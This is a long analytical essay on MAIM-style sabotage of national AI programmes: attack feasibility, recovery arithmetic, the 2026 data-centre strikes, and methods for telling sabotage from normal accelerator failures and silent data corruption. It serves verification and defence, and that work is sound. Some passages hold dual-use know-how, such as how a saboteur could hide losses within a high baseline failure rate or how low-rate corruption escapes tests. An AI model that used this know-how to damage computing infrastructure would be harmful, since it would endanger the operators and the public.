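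An attack on national capacity has to get past all three kinds of separation at once. In its analysis, MIRI gives this as the main reason to doubt that a cyberattack could do more than slow a programme. Because the accelerators differ in design and belong to different organisations, somebody would probably notice the attack and stop it, if necessary by turning off the power, before it reached most of them. MIRI cites Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme and probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Stuxnet is weak evidence for this, because attackers who want to stay hidden may deliberately damage only a few machines at a time.

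CrowdStrike's faulty update spread widely before the company could withdraw it, which suggests that an attack could do the same. But the update destroyed no computers, and no public case shows a remote attack destroying accelerators across several companies. Turning off the power would save the machines but would also interrupt the programme.

Physical attacks have to succeed at each site separately, though they don't depend on a shared flaw. Suppose a country's capacity is divided equally among 20 sites, and an attack on any one of them has an independent 80% chance of destroying it. The attacker would destroy 16 sites on average, but the chance of destroying all 20 is 0.8^20, or about 1%. A second attack on each survivor, with the same odds, would raise the chance of destroying all 20 to 44%, but by then the defenders would have had time to move work and strengthen their protection. A state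 that wanted to slow its rival might be content with destroying 16 sites, but one that feared for its survival might not, because the remaining four could be enough to finish the project.

### Why recovery matters most

AI computing capacity grows quickly, so an attack on the machines that exist today leaves alone the larger number still to come. Suppose that a country has 100 units of capacity and that planned deliveries will double its total every year. If an attack destroys a fraction f of the 100 units and deliveries continue as planned, capacity after t years is

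100 × (2^t − f).

It returns to 100 when 2^t = 1 + f, which takes about 11 months after a 90% loss. The last row of the table shows the case where the country also receives only half of the planned deliveries from then on.

| Damage | Time to regain the old capacity | Capacity after three years, compared with the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 50% destroyed | 7 months | 94% |
| 90% destroyed | 11 months | 89% |
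| 90% destroyed, deliveries halved | 18 months | 45% |

The growth rate is illustrative, and the first two rows understate the difficulty of rebuilding, since the defender would also need buildings, electricity and investors willing to fund sites that might be attacked. Still, the comparison shows why a single wave of destruction, however large, is a poor way to hold back a growing programme. The attacker would have to keep destroying new sites or cut off the supply of chips. Hendrycks and Khoja consider the supply chain fragile enough for powerful states to block it for months or years. Buying several brands of accelerator would not help much, since TSMC makes chips for both Nvidia and Google.

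Knowledge of how to train the models would also survive. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other in secret, which slowed both programmes without stopping them. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development. He calls this a limited sample, and a game can only reflect what its designers and players believe about sabotage.

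Hendrycks and Khoja want to delay superintelligence for some years, until states can agree on something more reliable, and do not claim that sabotage could stop it for ever. This goal is more modest than many of the criticisms assume, but it would still require either an attack on national capacity followed by continuing pressure, or a threat frightening enough to make the attack unnecessary. The published evidence makes the first two aims plausible for a capable state, but gives much less reason to think that any state could achieve the last two against a large country determined to rebuild.

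### What the 2026 strikes add to the argument

Wildeford and Delaney wrote in 2025 that the world regarded missile strikes on data centres as "beyond the pale". Iran and Ukraine have since struck commercial data centres with drones, which weakens that objection. But both were already at war, so their attacks are weak evidence of whether the United States or China would strike first in peacetime to stop a training run.

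Iran's purpose was also different. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* interprets the attacks as an attempt to restore deterrence by making the war costly for America's Gulf allies. Elisa Ewers of the Council on Foreign Relations gave a similar reading in Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026). According to Small Wars Journal (2026), an Iranian general threatened in April to attack the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi if the United States bombed Iran's power and desalination plants. This fits the same pattern, because the attack would have punished the United States for something unrelated to AI. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, argues that the strikes were meant to create hesitation about the UAE's AI plans and that they failed.

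The attacks on Yandex come closer to testing whether sabotage could stop a national AI programme, because they apparently targeted Russia's AI development. If the company is right that its supercomputers survived, the strikes interrupted its AI work without destroying the accelerators it depends on. They also show that a weaker country can reach several distant sites in quick succession, and the Gulf attacks show that repeated strikes can keep a cloud region down for months. Neither case shows a lasting reduction in a country's AI capacity.

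The attacker's identity was seldom in doubt, because Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility for the March strikes, and drone attacks are hard to mistake for equipment failure. These cases therefore provide no evidence about covert sabotage, where attribution would be hardest.

### Threatening the saboteur

Some proposals published in 2026 would use deterrence to protect AI projects rather than to restrain them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit to specific responses, such as sanctions and diplomatic penalties, if a state attacks its AI infrastructure or steals its models. A detailed and largely classified policy would guide officials, while a short public statement would be deliberately less specific. Wildeford and Delaney had earlier described a harsher version that combined a commitment to massive retaliation with hardened sites and secrecy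 about progress. They called it risky, though not obviously riskier than mutual sabotage without agreed rules.

Such a policy works against MAIM, which needs states to tolerate some sabotage of their most dangerous projects. It also depends on attribution, since the United States cannot impose sanctions on an unknown attacker, whereas MAIM's defenders say their theory does not. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) considers attacks on data centres that serve military AI plausible, and warns that a foreign state might also stir up existing local resentment of data centres and the power and water projects they need. Investigators could not then tell from the burnt equipment whether an arson attack by residents was a purely local crime or the result of a foreign campaign.

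Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They are partly right. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. But MAIM also encourages states to prepare attacks on each other's data centres, and those preparations could cause alarm. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, could not determine whether a race or a system of mutual sabotage carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation.

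## Establishing how often accelerators fail without an attacker

Forty accelerator failures in a week may be normal for a fleet of 25,000 but very unusual for a fleet of 1,000. To tell sabotage from wear, a monitor needs the baseline failure rate, which is the rate at which the hardware fails when nobody is attacking it.

Large clusters break down often even when each part is reliable. If a job needs N identical parts that each last M hours on average, the first failure comes after about M/N hours. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on the software that accelerators use to exchange data, cites an estimate for network links with a mean life of five years, or 43,800 hours. In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs with one link each, the first link would fail after about 26 minutes. An operator who treated every such failure as possible sabotage would open about 55 investigations a day.

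### Deciding what to count

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by time in service, usually measured in device-hours. For example, 1,000 accelerators running for a day add up to 24,000 device-hours, and 8,760 device-hours make a device-year.

Choosing which event to count is harder. An operator can count the errors that accelerators report, the jobs that stop, the nodes it takes out of service or the accelerators it replaces. Records from Delta, a research computer at the University of Illinois, show how much the choice matters. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) followed Delta's 448 Nvidia A100s for 895 days and its 608 H100s for 146 days, a total of about 1,340 device-years.

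| Event on Delta | Count | Per 100 accelerators a year |
|---|---|---|
| Critical error logged | 16,642 | about 1,240 |
| Job failed just after a GPU error | 3,359 | about 250 |
| Accelerator replaced | 6 | about 0.45 |

The machines logged nearly 2,800 errors for every accelerator the staff replaced. An auditor who compared one operator's error rate with another's replacement rate would find an enormous difference between two fleets that might be equally healthy.

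Many of Delta's errors were not hardware faults. About 64% were memory-management errors, which a user's buggy program can cause by trying to use memory it isn't allowed to access. These errors preceded nearly all the failed jobs. The total also counts each uncorrectable memory error twice, once when it occurs and again when the chip tries to switch to spare memory.

A faulty chip may log the same message repeatedly, so anyone counting errors needs a rule for repeats. Cui and colleagues counted identical messages from one GPU as a single error if they came within five seconds of each other. Two operators with different rules can report different error rates for the same behaviour.

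The choice of denominator can also mislead. The same errors on Delta's A100s work out to one every 1.4 hours across the whole system, one every 154 hours on an average node and one about every 650 hours on an average accelerator. The A100s were busy about half the time, so dividing by busy hours instead of all hours would roughly double the rate.

*Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes how Meta added AMD accelerators to an all-Nvidia fleet. According to the paper, the company tracks training failures, unplanned unavailability and hardware swaps separately for each brand. Swaps are the most useful measure for a monitor looking for destroyed hardware. Training failures give an earlier warning, but most of them don't involve destroyed hardware.

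### What operators have recorded

The Delta study's figures differ between two versions. The earlier one, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), covered 1,168 GPUs over 855 days, including 400 A40s, a less powerful model. It estimated that a node was available 99.5% of the time. The version published in November 2025 leaves out the A40s, covers more H100s and gives availability as 99.4% for A100 nodes and 99.3% for H100 nodes.

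The availability figures are calculations rather than direct measurements. An A100 node ran for 154 hours between errors on average and needed 0.88 hours to recover, so its availability was

154 / (154 + 0.88) ≈ 99.4%.

This assumes that every critical error takes the node out of service, which is pessimistic because so many errors come from faulty programs. Both versions also report 5,700 lost node-hours, although they cover different machines and dates. That figure would imply an availability of about 99.8% for the later version, so the lost hours need checking before anyone relies on them.

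A few bad accelerators can dominate such statistics, so a fleet-wide average can be inaccurate for almost every machine in the fleet. When Cui and colleagues excluded the worst GPUs for each type of error in their earlier study, the average time between errors on a node rose from 67 hours to 190.

The same pattern appears on newer hardware. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200s on which a Korean group trained a 102-billion-parameter model in 2025. Operators recorded 17 failures in 55 days. Five involved the NVLink connections between GPUs, two were memory errors, and in two others a GPU dropped off its server's internal connection. The rest included unreachable machines and poor performance.

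Over a longer period of 73 days, three of the cluster's 63 nodes accounted for more than half of the cases in which operators excluded a node from a job. But operators sometimes excluded a node because it had been slow or they did not trust it, so an inspector who counted exclusions as failures would overstate the damage.

Meta's Llama 3 run, which is older but much larger, used up to 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. 3dtested's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures* reports that only three of the incidents needed significant manual work, because software handled the others. The job could therefore restart without much help, but an accelerator that stopped it may still have needed repair.

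*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs. The rate for Llama 3 was about 3.8, if its servers held eight GPUs each. Hardware caused 78% of the recurring job's interruptions. GPU memory was the largest single cause, at 22.9%, while faulty GPU computation, once the leading cause, had fallen to 7.4%.

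*ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites IBM's often-repeated rate of 2–5% a month, which sounds far worse than any of these, as the share of nodes that have a hardware failure. That implies 24 to 60 failures per 100 nodes a year. If every node held eight accelerators and each failure involved only one of them, the rate would be 3 to 7.5 failures per 100 accelerators a year. The true rate could be lower, because some of the failures may be in the nodes' processors, memory or network cards.

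Li and colleagues also cite one failure every 7.9 hours on clusters of 1,024 GPUs. That equals 108 failures per 100 GPUs a year, which is implausibly high for dead chips, so the figure more likely counts stopped jobs.

### From interruptions to dead accelerators

The Llama 3 data allow a rough upper estimate of how many accelerators died. Of the 419 interruptions, 3dtested attributes 148 to GPU failures, including NVLink failures, and 72 to the GPUs' built-in memory. Suppose that each of these 220 interruptions was a separate dead accelerator. The run lasted 54 days on 16,384 accelerators, or 2,424 device-years, so the annual rate would be

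220 / 2,424 ≈ 9%.

The failure count used to calculate the annual rate may be wrong. The article lists 148 GPU failures as 30.1% of the 419 interruptions, but 148 is 35% of 419. If the percentage is right and the count is wrong, the annual rate falls to about 8%.

The number of accelerators that Meta had to replace may have been much lower. One bad accelerator can interrupt a job several times before anyone removes it. Some accelerators work normally after a reset, and an NVLink failure may come from a connector.

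The figures can also undercount failures. An interruption counts once even if several accelerators fail, and the figures leave out accelerators that failed while stored as spares or that technicians removed during the run's 47 planned stops. Fifty-four days is also a short period from which to estimate an annual failure rate, particularly if the machines were new.

| Fleet | Event counted | Per 100 accelerators a year |
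|---|---|---|
| Delta, A100s | Accelerator replaced | 0.4 |
| Delta, H100s | Accelerator replaced | 0.8 |
| IBM | Node had a hardware failure | 3–7.5 |
| Llama 3 | Interruption blamed on a GPU or its memory | 9 |
| Job on about 32,000 GPUs | Interruption of any kind | 10 |
| Llama 3 | Unexpected interruption of any kind | 17 |
| Lablup, B200s | Failure of any kind, including slowness | 22 |

The IBM and 32,000-GPU rows assume eight accelerators per node. The Delta rows are based on only four and two replacements, so the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 0.9% for the A100s and from 0.1% to 3% for the H100s. Even the top of those ranges is well below 9%, but Delta's machines were used less heavily than a training cluster's, and a heavily used fleet may well replace more. The B200 figure is based on 17 failures, which gives a plausible range of about 13 to 36. That range includes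 the Llama 3 rate, so the figure does not show that B200s are less reliable than H100s.

In a fleet of 100,000 accelerators, 9% a year works out to about 25 failures a day, while Delta's combined replacement rate works out to about one replacement a day. An operator who used the higher rate as its baseline for replacements could lose 20 accelerators a day to a saboteur and see nothing unusual.

### Why a mixed fleet needs several baselines

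New machines fail more often. While the Illinois staff were testing Delta, an error occurred somewhere in the system every nine minutes on average, compared with every 84 minutes once it was in normal use. Engineers call this pattern a bathtub curve, because failures are frequent at first, fall to a steady level and rise again as the equipment wears out. Cui and colleagues saw no clear trend after the early phase, so their data do not show when failures from wear begin to rise. A newly opened hall needs its own baseline failure rate, because its early failures will otherwise look like an attack.

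A newer chip can fail more often in some ways and less often in others, so an operator who used A100 history to judge H100s would expect the wrong number and kinds of failures. On Delta, an H100 had an uncorrectable memory error about every 10 years of operation and an A100 about every 32 years, mainly because the H100 has 2.4 times as much memory. The H100s had no NVLink errors, while the A100s had 1,922. Some of the improvement may only reflect a change in what the software logs.

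Operators that adopt another designer's chips encounter unfamiliar faults. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* reports that the training-failure rate of Meta's AMD accelerators has more than halved from its peak as engineers fixed problems that appeared only at scale, though it was still approaching the rate of the Nvidia fleet. A baseline measured in the first months would soon have greatly overstated the normal failure rate.

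Workload also affects failure rates. Delta's engineers noticed that failures of a control processor on the A100 often coincided with heavy machine-learning tests. If an A100 moves from occasional research jobs to continuous training, its error rate may rise without any tampering.

The evidence on cooling is weaker. Repeated heating and cooling can loosen the connection between a GPU and its server, and Cui and colleagues suspect that heat in the H100's stacked memory contributes to its errors. But Delta's two groups of accelerators were both liquid-cooled and ran at similar average temperatures, 40°C and 37°C. That makes the comparison between chips fairer, but the data can't show how a hotter room would affect failure rates. An operator can find out by recording failure rates separately for air-cooled and liquid-cooled halls.

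Production batches may matter most to an investigator, because a bad batch can produce a sudden group of failures that looks deliberate. None of these field studies reports rates by batch. To calculate these rates, an operator has to record each accelerator's manufacturing date or serial-number range when it arrives, because this information may be hard to recover after the parts have gone back to the maker.

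The operator's decisions also change the baseline. Computation errors became a smaller problem on the 32,000-GPU job partly because the operator removed faulty GPUs more aggressively. Between versions of the system, faults in devices on the servers' internal connection rose from a negligible share of interruptions to 18%. A monitor should start a new baseline after any large change in hardware, firmware or repair policy, but keep the old one for comparison.

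Suppose a fleet has 5,000 older accelerators that fail at 1% a year and 5,000 newer ones that fail at 4%. The operator expects 50 failures a year in the older group and 200 in the newer one. If sabotage adds 60 to the older group, its failures more than double, but the fleet's total rises only 24%, from 250 to 310. The fleet's average failure rate could also rise without sabotage. Buying another 5,000 of the newer model would raise it from 2.5% to 3% without any machine becoming less reliable.

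Failure rates are less certain for small groups. At 1% a year, 12,000 accelerators produce about ten failures a month, but a group of 4,000 produces only three or four, and chance alone can double that number in a given month. If a group has had no failures, its true annual rate is probably below 3 divided by the device-years observed. Five hundred accelerators that run for two months without a failure give about 83 device-years, so their annual rate could still be as high as 3.6%.

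Operators seem to have published little about failures in the newest rack-scale systems, in which as many as 72 accelerators work as one unit. Lablup's B200s are in ordinary eight-GPU nodes, so their failure rate is a poor guide to that of machines that share links and cooling across a whole rack. Owners of rack-scale systems will have to build a baseline from their own records, perhaps checked against the manufacturer's.

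Sabotage can also distort the baseline. If a saboteur has been damaging a few accelerators every week since the site opened, the "normal" failure rate already includes those losses. Comparing that rate with another site's, or with the manufacturer's warranty returns, can reveal this. The monitor should also exclude any period under investigation from the baseline until the cause is known.

Whole-system outages need a separate count. Delta had eight during the earlier study. Network problems caused three, the file system caused two, maintenance caused two, and a tornado that disturbed the power caused one. GPU errors caused none. If every accelerator is lost at once, the cause is therefore more likely to be something they share than the accelerators themselves.

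### Spares for ordinary failures

A job that needs every accelerator can continue only if the operator has spares to replace those that fail. Cui and colleagues simulated a month-long job on Delta's 608 H100s and found that it would need 31 spares, or about 5%, to be available 99.9% of the time. Lablup's cluster had a similar margin, with three spare nodes for 60 in use.

The earlier study by Cui and colleagues projected a need for 5–20% extra GPUs, depending on recovery time. With a 1% chance of failure each hour, 800 GPUs would need 20% extra if recovery took 40 minutes, but only 5% if it took five minutes.

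The average number of broken nodes is much smaller than the reserve. Delta's 152 H100 nodes are each unavailable about 0.75% of the time, so on average about one is down. The other spares cover times when several nodes happen to be down at once. If nodes fail independently, six spare nodes, or 24 accelerators, would be enough more than 99.9% of the time, which is close to the simulation's result.

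A larger fleet needs proportionally fewer spares because the number of failures varies less relative to the fleet's size. By the same method, 10,000 nodes would need spares equal to only about 1% of the fleet, so Delta's 5% doesn't apply to every cluster. This holds only while failures are independent. A bad firmware update could disable many nodes at once and use up the whole reserve in an hour.

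Slow repairs can matter as much as frequent failures. Suppose that 9% of accelerators fail each year, that each node holds eight, and that every failure takes its node out of service for 5.5 days. About 1.1% of nodes would then be out of service at any time. If repairs took 36.5 days, 7.2% would be.

*Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 72,550 repair tickets from four years on one large operator's platform. Tickets took 5.5 days on average when the problem stayed within one layer, such as the hardware or its firmware, and 36.5 days when it involved all four layers, from the hardware up to the software that assigns work. A long repair queue may therefore reflect difficult diagnosis rather than extensive damage.

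### The path from fault to repair

A failed accelerator normally passes through several steps before it returns to work or leaves the site, and each step should leave a record.

| Step | What happens | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The accelerator reports an error, or its job stops | Error code, time and serial number |
| Quarantine | The scheduler lets current jobs finish and sends no new ones | Time the node left service, and why |
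| Reset | Software restarts the job, the accelerator or the node | Command, account that issued it, and result |
| Test | The node runs a health check | Test version and result |
| Repair | A technician replaces the part | Ticket, technician and both serial numbers |
| Return | The node rejoins the cluster, and the old part goes to the maker or to disposal | Time back in service, and shipping or disposal record |

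Many faults don't require a hardware repair. In the scheme Lablup describes, some memory errors need only a restart of the job. An NVLink error requires a GPU reset, and a GPU that has lost its internal connection to the server requires a reboot of the whole node. For faults that need a reset or reboot, the system also isolates the node and moves the job to a spare.

The time a node spends out of service is a poor measure of damage. One H100 node on Delta took 19 hours to recover from a memory error, and five days later it took two minutes to recover from another, which the chip had contained. An A100 node was out for 23 hours after its control processor stopped responding, although it needed only a reboot. Part of such a delay can come from waiting for other jobs on the node to finish.

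The recorded cause can also be wrong. In the system Kulkarni and colleagues describe, the management software may misdiagnose a fault that the firmware reported correctly, or two automatic repairs may conflict. Almost half of the tickets involved faults that crossed between layers, but the operator's existing tests covered only about a fifth to a quarter of the routes faults could take. Investigators should therefore look at the original error messages as well as the cause on the ticket.

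The records are most useful when different systems keep them. For a replaced accelerator, they should normally show an error or a failed test before its removal, a gap in its job history and a new serial number in its place. If a repair ticket is the only evidence that an accelerator failed, the operator should ask to see the part.

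## Finding dead, slow and silently wrong accelerators

A failed accelerator usually looks the same as a working one, so operators find faults by watching how the machines behave. Dead accelerators are the easiest to find, slow ones are harder, and those that silently miscalculate are the hardest.

### Dead accelerators

The simplest check is a heartbeat, a short message that each node sends to a central monitor every few seconds. If several in a row fail to arrive, the monitor marks the node as unreachable. The cause may be a dead node, a broken network cable, a crashed operating system or a technician who turned the node off. The operator can then try to contact the node's baseboard management controller, which often has its own network connection. Receiving a heartbeat is only weak evidence that the accelerators work, because the node's CPU sends it and can keep running after all eight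 accelerators have died.

Faults in the accelerators themselves appear in the log of the driver, the software through which the operating system controls them. Nvidia's driver gives each kind of fault a number, called an XID code. For example, code 79 means that a GPU has dropped off the server's internal connection, and codes 145 and 149 mean an NVLink fault. Only ten of the 17 failures on the B200 cluster that Lablup analysed had such a code.

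The driver does not report faults in network cards or optical cables, or a slowdown in the connection between a GPU and its server. These made up about 13% of the faults on a group of ByteDance clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs, according to figures that Lablup reproduces from *Minder* (Deng, Shi and colleagues, 2025). A training job there had two faults a day on average, and each could halt it for hours while engineers looked for the machine responsible, a search that Minder automates.

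No single reading reliably warns operators of a failure in advance. Lablup compared 751 measurements from the period around ten failures and found none that stood out for every type of failure.

The scheduler, which assigns work to the nodes, keeps a third record of which nodes ran each job and whether the job finished. A finished job is better evidence than a heartbeat, because the accelerators had to take part in it. A gap in the record shows only that the node received no work. There is strong evidence that an accelerator is dead when the driver reports a fault, a job fails at the same moment and the accelerator still does not respond after a reboot.

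### Slow accelerators

Some nodes, which engineers call grey nodes, pass every standard check but do less work than they should. *Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) describes a system for finding them on a cluster of several thousand GPUs.

Heat is a common cause of slow GPUs. In one set of measurements, a GPU at 50°C ran at 1.93 gigahertz, while one at 77°C had slowed to 1.38 gigahertz, almost 30% less. Network faults are harder to detect. If a GPU's network adapter fails, the communication software sends the data through another GPU's adapter without raising an alarm. In one case this lengthened each training step from 8.4 seconds to 8.7, which would add about three and a half days over a million steps.

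The usual benchmark tests miss such problems. A burn-in test runs the chip at high load for a short time and mainly checks that it calculates correctly. The standard communication test lasts a few seconds and passes even if the data took an indirect route.

Guard instead monitors the nodes while they train. Every 30 to 60 seconds it collects each GPU's temperature, utilisation (the share of time it is busy), clock speed and power draw, along with the errors, speed and status of the network adapters. It compares these readings with those of other nodes on the same job, so it doesn't need fixed limits that suit only one chip model. It flags a node only if several readings stay unusual for several checks in a row.

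The response depends mainly on how much the training step has slowed. If training is unaffected, the operator keeps the node in use and monitors it more closely. If the step has slowed by about 10%, the operator waits for the next checkpoint before acting. If it has slowed by 20% or more, or training has stalled, the operator immediately replaces the node with a healthy one and restarts the job.

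A node that leaves the job runs a sweep, a one- to two-hour benchmark that measures the sustained speed of each GPU and of the connections between them. The node then runs a communication test with one other node, since two nodes proved enough to reveal most network faults. A node that passes returns to work. If a node shows GPU or network errors, the system tries increasingly drastic repairs and repeats the health check after each one. Staff replace a node that enters this process three times within a week.

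Guard also removes nodes early if they show no error that points to a repair. A node marked "terminated" in such a log may therefore still have working accelerators, and an auditor should not assume that it was destroyed.

With the full system, the average time between failures rose from 6.6 hours to 16.7, and the time for a training step fell from 17 seconds to 10. These are Amazon's own figures. The cluster initially used only 5% of its theoretical computing speed, so a cluster that already ran well would probably gain less.

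Comparing nodes with their peers can miss a problem that affects all of them. If a whole hall overheats, for example, every node slows down and none looks unusual. The operator therefore also needs a record of how fast the same test ran when the hall was known to be healthy.

A slow job doesn't always mean a faulty machine. Lablup cites a study in which 42.5% of training jobs had nodes that lagged behind, mostly because the software divided the work unevenly or paused to free memory. *Holmes* reports that some training steps on tens of thousands of GPUs took more than twice the normal time, and that these added more delay than outright failures did. Operators who don't time each step may miss these slowdowns. The B200 cluster's operators recognised slow nodes only by comparing training sessions.

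### How many flagged nodes are really degraded

Guard wrongly flagged 12.4% of 1,000 healthy samples and missed 7.8% of 1,000 degraded ones. With samples of this size, chance alone could move either rate by about two percentage points. Liu and colleagues don't explain how they determined which samples were truly degraded.

These rates can give a false impression, because half of the samples were degraded and a real fleet has far fewer bad nodes. Suppose that 1% of a fleet is degraded. The chance that a flagged node really is degraded is then

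(0.01 × 0.922) / (0.01 × 0.922 + 0.99 × 0.124) ≈ 7%.

In a fleet of 10,000 nodes, 100 of them degraded, the test flags 92 of the degraded nodes and 1,228 healthy ones, so about 7% of the flagged nodes are degraded. If every flagged node takes a second test with the same error rates, and the two tests' errors are independent, about 36% of the nodes flagged twice are degraded.

| Tests failed | Degraded nodes still flagged | Healthy nodes still flagged | Chance that a flagged node is degraded |
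|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 1,228 | 7% |
| 2 | 85 | 152 | 36% |
| 3 | 78 | 19 | 81% |

The drawback of the extra tests is that, after three of them, 22 of the 100 degraded nodes have passed at least once and returned to service.

In practice, repeated tests of a node are seldom independent. A healthy node that looks slow because warm air collects around its rack will look slow again an hour later. If half of the 1,228 healthy nodes failed the second test for the same reason as the first, 614 healthy nodes and 85 degraded ones would have failed both, so only 12% of the flagged nodes would be degraded. Tests can also miss the same fault repeatedly, since light tests will not reveal a fault that appears only under heavy load. Guard's sweep helps by running a different workload from the training job, but it tests the same node with the same sensors and usually the same cooling. Testing the node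 in another rack, or timing it with another instrument, would make the second result more informative.

A false alarm does little harm if it leads only to a test. Testing all 1,320 flagged nodes for two hours each takes about 1% of the fleet's working day. Replacing them all would waste more than 1,200 good machines.

The probability that a flag is correct also depends on what has just happened. If a cooling failure had degraded 20% of the nodes in a hall, a single flag there would be right about 65% of the time. An investigator can therefore trust the same test more after a suspected attack than an operator can on an ordinary day, provided separate evidence shows that many nodes were exposed.

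### Why routine tests miss wrong answers

Error-correcting codes protect the data in an accelerator's memory, but they do not check its arithmetic. Operators can check the arithmetic directly with a known-answer test, in which the accelerator performs a calculation whose result they already have. The two results must match to the last bit. Rounding makes the result depend on the order of the operations, so the software must perform them in the same order every time.

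Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, describe a cloud company that runs a small training job on each newly installed node and compares the output with stored values. They obtained 15 nodes that had failed the company's checks and paired each with a healthy one. In one experiment, 3 of the 15 made no errors. Another made errors less often when the experiment interrupted its work and lightened its load. A known-answer test can therefore pass a faulty machine because it runs the wrong workload or loads the machine too lightly.

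ByteDance had the same difficulty on a larger scale. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 GPUs with confirmed silent corruption from the company's clusters. Synthetic stress tests, the industry's usual method, missed more than 60% of them because many faults appeared only with particular numbers in particular circuits. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), from another ByteDance team, reports that offline diagnostic tools such as Nvidia's find about 70% of faulty GPUs, though a run takes several hours. The detection rates differ widely, probably because they describe different test suites, and another company could not safely assume either rate for its own fleet.

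Some faults also show up very rarely. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training program 50 times on a GPU they knew was faulty, and it went wrong once. At that rate, an inspector would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. Zheng and colleagues replayed the work that had revealed the fault in each of their GPUs. Some GPUs failed every time, but others failed as rarely as once in 100 million replays.

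Testing new machines is not enough. Only a quarter of ByteDance's cases were found before the GPUs entered service, and about 40% appeared after roughly a year. Once a GPU started making errors, it usually made more over time.

The errors are easy to mistake for software bugs. ByteDance once started ten training runs from the same checkpoint, and at least six showed sudden jumps in the loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts its training data. The jumps came at different steps, whereas a software bug would normally cause them at the same step each time. In another case, a GPU miscounted some items, and the job later crashed in code that was correct.

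### Which wrong answers harm a model

Real faulty GPUs are scarce and unpredictable, so several teams have simulated them. The largest study of permanent defects is *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026). The team, which includes Nvidia engineers, simulated defects in the circuits of an H100 and recorded more than 6,000 patterns of resulting errors. They took the patterns that the chip's own protection would miss and reproduced them on one of 16 GPUs during training. They completed 7,664 training runs with two small language models, varying how often the fault occurred, when it began, which calculation it affected and which number format the training used.

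In 57–76% of the runs, depending on the model and format, the final model predicted text as well as one trained without faults, to within 1%. The results for the smaller model show what happened in the other runs.

| Number format | Unchanged | Finished, but changed | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16-bit) | 72% | 11% | 17% |
| BF16 (16-bit, wider range) | 67% | 6% | 27% |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 58% | 0.5% | 42% |

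Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8 as the most resilient format because almost every FP8 model that finished was sound. An operator who mainly wants to avoid interruptions might rank it last. But a crash helps detection, because somebody will investigate it. Runs that finish with a worse model are more dangerous, and some of the FP16 models that finished were about 600% worse on the study's measure of prediction error.

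When the fault occurred in 1% of training steps or fewer, the finished model was as good as one trained without it. Damage appeared from 5% upwards, and faults that began early in training did more harm than later ones. Errors in a layer's output, or in the error signal that one layer passes back to the previous one, caused the most crashes. Errors in the corrections to the model's parameters had little effect, partly because training averages those corrections over all 16 GPUs, 15 of which were healthy.

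Many training programs raise an alarm when a calculation has no valid result and returns NaN ("not a number"). Some of the simulated faults triggered this alarm, but others made the model worse without producing a NaN, or shifted its parameters while the loss looked normal. Some models with near-normal prediction scores still did worse afterwards on tests of reading and reasoning.

*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why NaN and infinity alarms miss so much. The team simulated defects in a data-centre GPU and examined about 600 million wrong values. Only 1.01% were NaN or infinity, and about half were zeros, which look like ordinary data. The share of faults that the alarms miss could differ, because one fault can produce many wrong values and a value that looks harmless at first may become a NaN later in the calculation. Still, Lei and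 colleagues found that most of the incidents they detected in real training jobs had escaped these alarms.

Simulation studies differ on where errors do the most damage. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) found that nearly all the measurable harm came from the backward pass, the half of each training step that computes how to adjust the parameters. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also found lasting harm from the forward pass, caused by errors in the model's "queries" and "keys", the values that determine which words it relates to each other. These errors barely changed the loss at first but left the largest change at the end, while most other forward-pass errors caused a visible jump that faded. The size of the faults may explain the difference, since Xia and colleagues corrupted 100,000 values at a time,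 while Altenbernd and colleagues confined each fault to a small part of one GPU.

All these simulations used models far smaller than the leading ones, and most deliberately made faults more frequent than in practice. The real faulty nodes that Ma and colleagues tested are better evidence of what happens, although there were only 15. Most of them did little visible harm. During training from scratch, the loss matched that of the healthy node even as the parameters drifted away from the correct ones. But one node ruined a model near the end of its training on a question-answering task. The finished model scored zero, against 91% for the healthy node's model. The same node produced normal models for other tasks, so a normal model is weak evidence that the accelerator is healthy. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, published in *IEEE Micro*,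 reports a similar finding from faulty hardware and links the damage closely to how stable the training already was.

### Catching errors during training

The most thorough check is to do all the work twice and compare the results, but that takes twice the computing capacity. If the results differ, finding out which one is wrong requires a third calculation or a trusted reference.

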